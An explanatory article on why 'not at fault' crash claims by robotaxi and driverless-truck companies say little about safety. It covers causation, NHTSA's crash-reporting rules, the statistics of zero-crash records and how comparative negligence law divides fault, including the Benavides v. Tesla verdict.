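# Is Never Being Legally at Fault a Meaningful Safety Measure for AI Systems?

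## Fault, cause and harm: three different questions about one incident

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that a computer drives with nobody at the wheel. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and today's driverless taxis are Level 4. Within set limits, such as particular streets or kinds of weather, a Level 4 system does all the driving and needs no human ready to take over. Many ordinary cars have Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites Waymo's own figures of 74,000 miles driven there without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024.

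Companies that run driverless cars often respond to crashes by saying their system was not at fault. Some people who follow the industry think only at-fault crashes should count against a driverless vehicle. Others, including Phil Koopman, an engineer with almost thirty years in self-driving safety, want to count every crash the vehicle was part of, whoever was to blame. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman attributes the at-fault-only view to some of the industry's supporters, especially Waymo's more vocal ones. He also notes that people say "no fatal crashes" when they should say "no at-fault fatal crashes".

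### One crash, three questions

Suppose a driverless taxi is doing 30 mph on a city street. Its software mistakes a puff of steam for an obstacle, and the taxi brakes hard. The driver behind has been following too closely and runs into the back of it. The taxi's passenger hurts her neck.

**Who is legally at fault?** Legal fault is a finding by a court, an insurer or a police officer that a party broke a legal duty and is responsible for some or all of a harm. An insurer might well blame the driver behind for leaving too little room to stop. It might also split the blame, because many places apply comparative negligence, which assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility and adjusts the damages to match. If the insurer puts all the blame on the driver behind, the taxi company can truthfully log a crash in which its vehicle was not at fault.

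**What caused it?** Courts usually start by looking for a but-for cause, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened, whether or not anyone was at fault. Justice Neil Gorsuch described the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The case was about employment discrimination, but he illustrated the test with a road accident. One driver runs a red light, the other fails to signal a turn, and each failure can be a but-for cause of the collision. Similarly, the taxi passenger would have been fine without the needless braking, and probably also with a longer gap behind the taxi. The crash therefore has at least two but-for causes, regardless of the insurer's finding.

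Lawyers deliberately separate cause from liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the conventional view in English-speaking legal systems has two tiers. A court first looks for cause in fact, mostly with the but-for test, and then for "proximate" cause, a much vaguer requirement that the harm not be too remote, freakish or unforeseeable. Courts also sometimes excuse a but-for cause when the blameworthy part of the conduct made no difference, though the entry describes this practice as inconsistent. For example, a careful motorist with an expired licence might hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The injury would not have happened if the motorist had stayed at home, but renewing the licence would not have prevented it. "Not at fault" can therefore mean that the party broke no duty, that it broke one which had no bearing on the harm,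 or that the harm was too remote, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

**Would there have been less harm with another driver?** To answer this, an analyst takes the AI system out of the situation and puts in a reference driver, a real or modelled driver who meets the same traffic. The result is the counterfactual harm reduction:

*harm reduction = harm that would have occurred without the AI system − harm that occurred with it*

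A positive number means that the system prevented harm. An attentive human would have driven on through the steam, so the taxi crash scores zero injuries minus one, or minus one. (A jumpy human who also braked would bring it back to about zero, so a lot hangs on the choice of reference driver.)

The harm question and the but-for test both imagine a change to the incident, but the but-for test removes the taxi's trip, while the harm question puts a typical human driver in the taxi's place. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars. The taxi brakes at once and bumps the child at walking pace, where a typical human driver would have reacted later and hit the child at 20 mph. Without the trip, the child would have no bruise, so the trip is a but-for cause of the bruise. With a human driving instead, the child would be in hospital. The taxi therefore caused a small harm and prevented a larger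 one, and neither conclusion depends on who was at fault.

Crashes that never happen leave no record, so counting incidents one by one misses most of what a good driver prevents. Researchers instead compare a whole fleet's crash involvement rate with a human benchmark. The involvement rate is the number of crashes the fleet's vehicles were part of per million miles, whoever was at fault. The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. For example, a hypothetical fleet that drives 10 million miles and has 30 crashes, none of them its fault, has an involvement rate of 3 per million miles. If the benchmark is 5, human drivers would have had about 50 crashes over that distance, so the fleet avoided about 20. If the benchmark is 2, they would have had about 20, so the fleet added about 10 even though it was never at fault.

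### Who starts a conflict and who has to react

Two more terms describe a crash without assigning blame. The initiator is the road user whose action starts a dangerous conflict, and the responder is the one who has to react to it. In the steam example, the taxi is the initiator, and the driver behind it, whom the insurer blamed, is the responder.

Koopman recounts a similar real crash, in which a robotaxi turned in front of an oncoming car that was speeding. The car hit the side of the robotaxi, and one person in each vehicle was injured. The company held that the other driver was mostly at fault. That may be legally correct, but the robotaxi's turn still started the conflict.

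### The four combinations

Fault and causal contribution can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. "Contribution" here means something narrower than passing the but-for test. When a lorry hits a taxi waiting at a red light, the taxi's presence is trivially a but-for cause, because there would have been no collision if the lane had been empty. The taxi contributed in the narrower sense only if something about how it drove, such as its braking or where it stopped, made a difference.

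| | Its driving contributed to harm | Its driving did not contribute to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **It broke a legal duty** | It fails to yield to a fire engine on an emergency call, and the collision injures its passenger. | It rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction. |
| **It broke no legal duty** | It brakes hard for no good reason, and a driver following too closely hits it. | It waits at a red light, and an inattentive driver hits it. |

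The fire engine and stop sign examples are based on real events described in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). The robotaxi had a green light when it met the fire engine, which was crossing on red with its siren and lights on. Road rules still required the robotaxi to yield. Koopman and Widen report that it broke this rule but don't report a court verdict, so this example shows only likely legal fault.

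In the stop-sign case, a driving automation system's makers had programmed it to roll through stops at up to 5.6 mph, in breach of traffic law. The case does not quite fit the table, because a police officer could write a ticket, but at an empty junction nobody is injured, so there is no legal fault in the full sense of answering for a harm. A tally of at-fault crashes would never include this behavior, though it led to a recall for safety defects.

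There are also real cases similar to the unneeded braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox had contributed to four collisions by braking hard. The agency was looking for a defect and made no finding on legal fault.

Real crashes won't always fit in one cell. Under comparative negligence, a robotaxi can be 30% at fault, and the left-turn crash probably belongs between the two rows.

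### What the Standing General Order collects

Much of the US public record on these crashes exists because of the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires the companies it names (106 as of May 2026) to report crashes involving automated driving. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

Its definition of a crash does not depend on fault. A vehicle is involved if it hits another road user or property, or if its steering, braking, acceleration or other performance contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact. So if the taxi's needless braking made the driver behind swerve into a lamp post, the crash would involve the taxi even if the two vehicles never touched. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's notice on renewing the order, explains that the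 agency wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would have few judgment calls to make.

The automation must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. A company therefore can't leave a crash out because a human grabbed the wheel a second before impact. How quickly it must report depends on how bad the crash was:

- Within five days of learning of it, if anyone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag went off, or if a vehicle needed towing.
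- By the fifteenth of the following month, if the crash did none of those things but probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage.
- By that same monthly date for damage of $1,000 or less, but only if the driverless vehicle was the sole vehicle involved or did the striking.

These rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above. For Level 2 cars, only serious crashes are reportable, and a tow-away alone does not make a crash reportable.

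The $1,000 threshold is new. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its driverless one and does less than $1,000 of damage, with no hospital visit, tow or similar consequence. If the taxi's passenger goes to hospital with her neck injury, the company must report the crash within five days. If she is unhurt and the bumper has a $600 scuff, nobody has to report it, although the company would have had to before June 2025. The company would still have to report the crash if the taxi had run into the car ahead and left the same $600 scuff.

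There is a decent case for the change, since the older reports include many trivial incidents. Teoh and colleagues reviewed 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that 76 were not crashes, including cars running over small road debris and a parking gate arm coming down on a car. NHTSA meant the new limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless one, and in its experience minor fender benders seldom lead to a useful investigation. The agency also concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and it relies on the more serious cases, complaints and press reports to detect when this happens.

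The new reporting rule skews crash counts, though. Low-damage collisions between vehicles now stay in the record if the driverless vehicle hit the other one, but not if it was hit, even when its own braking helped cause the crash. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may be due as much to the rule as to better driving.

The companies write the reports themselves, giving the vehicle, month, road and crash scene, whether police investigated, and a narrative of what happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that first reports may be incomplete, because a company must file even if it has not verified the facts or does not agree with them. Companies may also request confidentiality for the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its permitted operating conditions. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing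 nonprofit, objected in comments to the agency that details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be secret. Losing the narrative matters most here, because it is often the only place a reader could learn that the taxi braked for nothing.

Consumer Reports raised a second problem: a company's duty to report a crash begins only when it has "notice" of the crash. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its Level 2 system two weeks later, from a social media post. This problem is probably smaller for driverless fleets, whose cars carry many sensors and tend to send back detailed data.

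NHTSA doesn't collect mileage or fleet size under the order, so nobody can calculate a crash involvement rate from the reports alone. The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism for defects and says it is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo with human drivers because, they say, the other companies running highly automated vehicles release very limited figures or none. In May 2026 NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage to the reports and left the order unchanged, though it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

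## Checking what a "never at fault" claim counts

NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage, so most of what the public hears about a fleet's record comes from the company that runs it. The company often states how far the fleet has driven without a certain kind of event. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company's driverless freight trucks had covered 370,000 miles by April with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". In July, Tesla (2026) told investors that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car, with "zero notable incidents".

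Neither company said "never legally at fault", but people easily hear it that way. Electric Cars Report, a news site, put the words "Zero At-Fault Collisions" in a heading above an earlier version of Aurora's claim, although Aurora had only spoken of collisions attributed to its system. Five questions help to pin down what such a claim means:

1. Which events count? A company might count every collision, or only those above some level of damage, or only those with the software in control.
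2. Who put the label on each event: a court, an insurer, a police officer or the company?
3. What rule did they use, and has the company published it?
4. How many miles does the claim cover, on what roads and in what weather?
5. Which cases are still open, and which ended in a settlement? A settlement usually closes a case with no finding of fault, so a company can pay for a crash and still say that nobody ever found it at fault.

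The answer to the first question can depend on how long before the crash the system was last on. The Office of Senator Markey objected in a letter that Tesla's statistics for Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system it sells to ordinary drivers, include a crash only if the system was on at the time or within the five seconds before. A crash ten seconds after the driver takes over would therefore be missing from Tesla's figures, though it falls within the SGO's 30-second window.

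### Aurora's "attributed" collisions

By June 2026, Aurora had logged about 440,000 driverless miles. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) repeated the claim of zero attributed collisions, now over "hundreds of thousands" of miles. Aurora doesn't explain in either document what "attributed" means or who decides. Presumably its own staff review each collision and judge whether their system caused it. Without knowing the rule they apply, outsiders can't tell whether this test is stricter or looser than legal fault. It could be stricter, for example, if the staff accept responsibility for needless braking that an insurer would excuse.

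The claim also covers only a small part of Aurora's driving. The company had logged over 5.3 million commercial miles by the end of April, and its driverless miles equaled about 7% of that total. It ran most of the rest with a human operator in the truck. Aurora describes one collision in which another vehicle veered into the side of its trailer at more than 65 mph, and the operator on board took control and pulled over safely. The claim would exclude this crash both because the truck had an operator and because the other driver veered into it.

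The word "driverless" also needs checking. In the spring letter, Aurora looked forward to new trucks that would run "without a partner-requested observer", which implies that its earlier driverless trucks carried one at least some of the time. Aurora doesn't explain in the letter what the observer could do. If the observer could stop the truck, a human was partly responsible for the clean record.

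Weather matters for the fourth question. According to Electric Cars Report, bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Human truckers drive through a lot of that weather, so a fair comparison would have to exclude their miles in those conditions too. Aurora has since approved its system for more kinds of rain, which should reduce this problem.

The SGO data allow a partial check of the claim. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, went through the filings for June 2026 and listed one from Aurora. That filing doesn't contradict the claim, because the order also covers crashes with an operator at the wheel and crashes where someone else hits the truck. But it means that Aurora's "zero attributed collisions" is not the same as "zero collisions". Checking the claim fully would mean looking up each filing,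 seeing whether the truck was running driverless, and asking Aurora why it attributed the crash to somebody else.

### Tesla's "notable" incidents

Tesla's claim came from Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, who did not define "notable" either. He also said that any reports had been of "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", which is easier to check.

The filings for June 2026 support his claim. Alvarez found two Tesla reports that month, both involving an empty, stationary robotaxi. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the Tesla, which was waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a parked vehicle reversed into a robotaxi parked in an alley. It is hard to see how either Tesla could have avoided being hit. Companies must still report crashes in which their vehicle hits another, even if the damage is minor, so Tesla would have breached the order if it had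 failed to report a robotaxi hitting another car.

The claim depends heavily on the word "unsupervised", though. Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and introduced its first unsupervised robotaxis around the end of that year. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* covers crashes up to January 2026, including two with minor injuries. Alvarez counts 17 incidents up to March. Other drivers hit the Tesla in most of them, but *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* describes at least two in which the robotaxi clipped its mirror on another vehicle.

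Teleoperators are staff who drive the car from a distance. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that one took over in July 2025 at the safety monitor's request, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor aboard, so both crashes fall outside the 380,000 miles. They are harder to reconcile with Elluswamy's broader statement on the same call that the whole robotaxi program had "an impeccable safety record".

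Tesla has reported at least one more remote-operator collision, which Walford (2026) covered in July in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. If it happened on an unsupervised trip before the call, it is an exception to the statement that others had hit stationary Teslas, unless Tesla leaves remote driving out of the count. One reason to leave it out is that a human was driving. But a passenger depends on the whole service, including its remote staff, and a company should at least say whether it counts these collisions.

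Until 2026, outsiders could check very little of this because Tesla had asked NHTSA to redact parts of its reports as confidential business information. Engadget and others could describe the teleoperator crashes only after the unredacted text became public.

A claim of zero also covers only the driving done before it was made. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's driverless distance had grown to nearly 3.2 million kilometers, or about 2 million miles, according to Su Yang (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. The company had also started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car it built for driverless service. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a figure of eight Cybercab crashes in about two months. That figure counts crashes regardless of fault, so by itself it neither refutes the July claim nor shows that the Cybercab drives badly.

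One September report is a better test of the wording. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi with two riders that drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 mph. One rider later said they had sought medical care. The car was moving, and no other road user hit it. It is unclear whether Tesla would call this notable. A court might well blame whoever left the pothole, but a careful human driver might have slowed down or steered around it. A published definition would settle in advance whether such a case counts.

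Some safety matters under review never appear in a crash count. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on October 9 the agency opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### Cruise's "primary contributor"

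In April 2023, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, compared its first million driverless miles with human driving in similar conditions. It reported 54% fewer collisions overall and 92% fewer in which its car was the "primary contributor". Both figures cover the same cars and miles, so the difference between them comes entirely from sorting the collisions by who contributed most.

A cautious robotaxi that other drivers keep running into would produce the same gap, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But readers could check the first figure by counting crashes, while to accept the second they also had to trust the sorting. Cruise deserves some credit for publishing both figures, which neither Aurora nor Tesla did with its zero. The figures are now historical, because Cruise lost its California permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit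 first, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

### How much zero events can show

Suppose the definitions are all in order and the count really is zero. How good does the driving have to be to produce that? If at-fault crashes happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

*P(no crashes) = e^(−λn)*

The highest crash rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is the λ at which this chance is 5%. That rate is ln(20)/n, or almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 440,000 miles, the upper bound is 6.8 crashes per million miles, or one every 147,000 miles. A fleet that crashed that often would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record over 440,000 miles.

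Human drivers average about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, according to NHTSA data cited by TechSpot, a technology news site. That is 2 per million miles, well under the bound. The table shows how often human drivers with that average would have had no such crash over the same distances.

| Record | Miles | Highest rate still open (per million miles) | Crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that humans would have none |
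|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, April 2026 | 370,000 | 8.1 | 0.74 | 48% |
| Tesla, July 2026 | 380,000 | 7.9 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Aurora, June 2026 | 440,000 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 41% |
| Hypothetical fleet | 1,500,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5% |

So ordinary human drivers would match Aurora's June record about two times in five.

This is only an illustration, and the human crash rate could be too high or too low. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault, which makes it too high for a comparison of at-fault crashes. If humans were at fault in half of their crashes, they would average 0.44 at-fault crashes over 440,000 miles and would have none 64% of the time. But the rate also misses the many crashes that never reach the police. TechSpot also gives an estimate that allows for these, of one crash per 200,000 miles. At that rate, the chance of having no crashes at all, regardless of fault, falls to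 11%.

The right comparison for Aurora would be professional truckers on the same highways, in the weather its trucks accept, rather than an average over all vehicles and roads. Highways have almost no pedestrians or crossing traffic, so at-fault crashes there are probably rarer per mile, and a record of zero would then be even weaker evidence of safety. If these truckers had one at-fault crash per 2 million miles (a made-up figure), 80% of them would drive 440,000 miles without one. The SGO data won't help much with trucks yet either. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) sorted 1,493 reported crashes by type for NHTSA, and only 37 of them involved heavy vehicles.

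Companies also choose when to announce a record. If five fleets each drove as well as the average human in the table, about two would have a clean record at 440,000 miles. Those two would be likely to mention it in a letter to shareholders, while the other three would probably not mention their records.

The clean record still rules out a very bad system. One with an at-fault crash every 50,000 miles would have had less than one chance in 6,000 of reaching 440,000 miles without any. The record can't separate a good driver from a mediocre one, but more miles will fix this fairly soon. Aurora plans to have over 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and its trucks for the haulage firm Werner are on pace for more than 225,000 miles a year each. Two hundred trucks at that pace would cover 3 million miles in less than a month. If the record stayed clean, that would be enough to put the rate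 below 1 per million miles, though the rate would still count only "attributed" collisions.

### Who writes the description

An outsider checking a company's label usually ends up reading the SGO narratives, which the company wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, incidentally tested how much this can mislead a reader. Jang collected 2,450 separate incidents from 2021 to 2026 and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify each crash from its narrative, including which vehicle struck the other. The reports also have separate fields for the part of each vehicle that made contact. Jang withheld these fields from the model and used them to check its answers.

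According to the key, the driverless vehicle was the striker in 26 crashes. The model recognised only 7 of them, although it was instructed to use only the geometry of the contact. The driverless vehicle was the striker in 10.7% of crashes in the contact data, but in only 4.1% in the model's reading. Jang attributes this to the model drifting toward the operator's framing of events.

Overall accuracy would not have shown this. The model got the striking role right in 87% of the crashes that Jang could score, but the driverless vehicle is usually the one that gets hit. A reader who always answered "the other vehicle struck it" would also score well, yet would miss every crash in which the driverless vehicle struck the other one, and those are the crashes that matter for this question.

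With only 26 crashes, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 46%, and another model or a person might do better. Contact areas can also mislead, since a car with front damage may have been standing still when someone reversed into it. And striking another vehicle isn't the same as being at fault. Still, the errors favored the operators, and anyone who uses a language model to sort these reports by fault should expect the same bias.

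Narratives also omit facts that the company recorded elsewhere in the same report. Jang found that the narrative left out the injury or the airbag in at least 18 of 241 injury crashes and 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment. For police involvement, the figure was at least 237 of 512. Many of these omissions may be innocent, because a company that has already ticked a box for the police has little reason to repeat it in the narrative. But a reader who relies on the narrative alone will think some crashes were milder than they were.

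Companies even differ in how they record who was driving. For a car with nobody in it, Waymo lists the operator type as "None", whereas Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" returns 456, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576. A study of "driverless crashes" that used the narrower search would consist almost entirely of Waymo's crashes and leave out Cruise's.

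The narrative in a crash report is sometimes more revealing than the data fields. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11328* lists a Waymo car's speed as 0 mph in a collision with a box truck in Austin, so a tally would count the car as stationary. According to the narrative, the car had been waiting at a red light, moved a short way into the junction on green, signalled left and slowed to a stop. "Stationary" thus covers both a car that has been parked in an alley for an hour and one that set off and stopped again a moment before the collision. Tesla's statement that others had hit its stationary cars would be true in both cases, but the robotaxi's own driving could have helped cause the crash only in the second.

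Operators sometimes describe their own vehicle's part in a crash plainly. Avride, another robotaxi company, wrote in NHTSA's *Report 31101-13624* that its car was changing lanes in Dallas at 7 mph when its front right side made contact with a heavy truck that was going straight. NHTSA later cited this and other Avride reports when it opened a preliminary evaluation of the company's driving system. The agency started from the same operator-written text that anyone can download, and it read the reports side by side, which makes a repeated mistake much easier to see than in a single report. As in the Zoox case, the agency is looking for defects, so Avride could fail the evaluation without being found at fault in any of the crashes.

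## How courts and insurers divide fault

Insurers settle most crash claims with each other or with the injured person, and a judge or jury decides the few they can't settle. They all work mainly from the law of negligence, and an insurer's offer is largely a guess at what a court would do. A police officer's ticket or crash report may affect the result, but it doesn't bind a civil court. NHTSA can make a company fix a defect, but it doesn't decide who pays for a crash.

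### The steps of a negligence claim

In the earlier example, a taxi brakes for a puff of steam and the driver behind runs into it. If the passenger sues the taxi company for a neck injury, she has to prove five things, and her claim fails if even one is unproven.

1. Duty. The company owed her care. This is easy, since anyone who puts a car on the road owes reasonable care to the people in and around it. In California, a carrier that takes paying passengers owes them "the utmost care".
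2. Breach. The company fell short of that care. She could say of a human driver that a reasonable person would not have braked for steam. With software, she has to find fault with a product or with somebody's work on it.
3. Cause in fact. She would not have been hurt but for the breach.
4. Proximate cause. The harm was not too remote or freakish. A neck injury from hard braking in traffic is about as foreseeable as injuries get.
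5. Damages. She suffered a loss that money can compensate. If she had stepped out unhurt, she would have no claim, however bad the braking.

Breach is where fault and harm come apart most clearly. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

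*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose needless braking injures 20 people a year across a fleet, with an average loss of $30,000 each, and the only fix costs $1 million a year. The expected loss is $600,000 a year, less than the cost of the fix, so under Hand's formula the company does not breach its duty by leaving the software alone, even though 20 people a year still get hurt. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and many would object to it. But negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, so some preventable harm will involve no legal fault even if courts decide every case correctly.

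### What 20% of the fault is worth

For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, American courts applied contributory negligence, under which a claimant who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. The rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), an English case about a man who rode his horse too fast into a pole left across the road.

The California Supreme Court gave up that rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), which concerned a crash much like one a robotaxi might have. In 1968, Nga Li turned left across oncoming traffic in Los Angeles, and a cab that had entered the intersection on a yellow light at an unsafe speed hit her car. The trial judge found that she had also been careless, so she got nothing. The Supreme Court adopted pure comparative negligence, under which a claimant loses only the part of the damages that matches her own share of the fault. It declined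 to bar claimants who were mostly to blame, reasoning that a cut-off would only move the all-or-nothing point.

Most other states did adopt a cut-off. Under a 50% bar, a claimant recovers only if her share is below 50%. Under a 51% bar, she can still recover at exactly 50%, but not above it. If *f* is her share of the fault and *D* her damages, she receives

*D × (1 − f)*

as long as *f* is within the limit, and otherwise nothing.

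Suppose a human driver turns left in front of a driverless car that is a little slow to brake. She is 80% responsible, the driverless car is 20% responsible, and her injuries come to $100,000.

| Rule | When she can recover | What she gets | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | Always | $20,000 | California (*Li*), Arizona (Revised Statutes § 12-2505) |
| 51% bar | Her share is 50% or less | $0 | Texas (Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 33.001) |
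| 50% bar | Her share is below 50% | $0 | Georgia (Official Code § 51-12-33) |
| Contributory negligence | Her share is zero | $0 | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia |

The two bars give different results only when the claimant is exactly half to blame. She would then get $50,000 in Texas and nothing in Georgia.

Waymo operates in California, Arizona, Texas and Georgia. If this crash happened in both Phoenix and Atlanta, with the same slow braking by a Waymo car, Waymo's insurer would owe $20,000 in Phoenix and nothing in Atlanta. Atlanta would probably have no record of the car's 20% share of the fault either, because a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings would turn the case down. Koopman objects to blame-based safety metrics partly because state rules, which nobody designed for engineering, produce inconsistent tallies. A company that moved more of its driving from California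 to Texas could see its paid claims per mile fall without any change to its software.

The company can claim for its own losses too. If the crash did $30,000 of damage to the driverless car, the company could recover 80% of that, or $24,000, in any of those four states. In Virginia it would get nothing, because its 20% share of the fault would bar the claim.

All these limits concern the claimant's own carelessness, so they don't affect a pedestrian who was standing on the pavement when the two cars collided. She can recover her whole loss, but states differ on how much each party at fault must pay. In Arizona, each usually pays only its own share. In California, each is liable for all of her economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of her pain and suffering. A robotaxi company that was 20% at fault in California could have to pay the entire hospital bill if the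 other driver had no money or insurance, so the amount a company pays is a poor guide to its share of the fault.

### The driver behind

In many states, courts presume that a driver who runs into the car ahead was negligent, but the driver can rebut that presumption. In *Birge v. Charron* (2012), the Florida Supreme Court held that evidence of the front driver's negligence is enough to overcome it, and the jury then divides the fault. Texas courts treat a rear-end collision as some evidence of the rear driver's negligence, but not enough by itself to prove it.

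Blaming the driver behind is sensible in ordinary traffic, because drivers should leave enough room to stop, but it works less well when the car in front is a driverless taxi that brakes for things that aren't there. The driver behind would have to show that the taxi had no good reason to brake. Most of the evidence for that is in the taxi company's logs, and nobody is likely to hire an expert to read them over a $3,000 repair. Insurers will therefore tend to blame the driver behind, and a fleet with a braking problem could build up a long list of crashes in which it was "not at fault". An adjuster (the insurance employee who assesses a claim) normally deals with a single crash and has no reason to look for a pattern.

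### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known division of fault between a person and a driving system followed a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the resulting verdict was the first from a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

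In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million (Reuters, 2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict didn't require him to pay anything. Florida jurors can assign a percentage of fault to someone who isn't a defendant, and a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensatory damages. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

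Tesla's main argument was that McGee was the only cause. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee himself admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. That makes his distraction a but-for cause, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) puts it, but a crash can have several of those. The plaintiffs' case was that Tesla could have prevented the crash as well. They pointed to three missing features:

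- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

It is hard to know whether any of these would have changed the outcome. Tesla called the plaintiffs' experts speculative on this point, and the objection has some force for the camera, since a man who ignores a stop sign might also ignore a warning chime. Geofencing is harder to dismiss. If it had kept Autopilot from switching on, McGee would have known that he was steering the car, and he might have left the phone on the floor. He might have reached for it anyway, as many drivers of ordinary cars do.

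The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, so the 33% is not a finding that Tesla was careless. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), also filed in support of Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product "not reasonably safe".

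So a company could lose a case like this and still say truthfully that no jury ever found it negligent. (Tesla would have trouble saying that it came out of this one blameless, because punitive damages in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation argues that the evidence fell well short.)

The risk-utility test is probably the closest liability law comes to considering harm prevented, because it compares what happened with what another design would have done. The Chamber reasonably uses it to argue that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would also have made the car brake for more phantom threats, and that cars behind might then have hit it. But because the test compares one design with another, a system could prevent far more crashes than it causes, measured against human drivers, and still fail because an inexpensive extra feature would have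 prevented a few more. It could also pass while doing worse than an ordinary driver, if nobody knew how to build a better one.

The outcome also depended heavily on who got hurt. If McGee had been injured and sued, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Florida still had a pure rule for crashes in 2019, so he might have collected a third of his damages there, but the state switched to a 51% bar in 2023. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. It also reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. A tally of verdicts would therefore reflect who was hurt and where they were more than how Autopilot performed.

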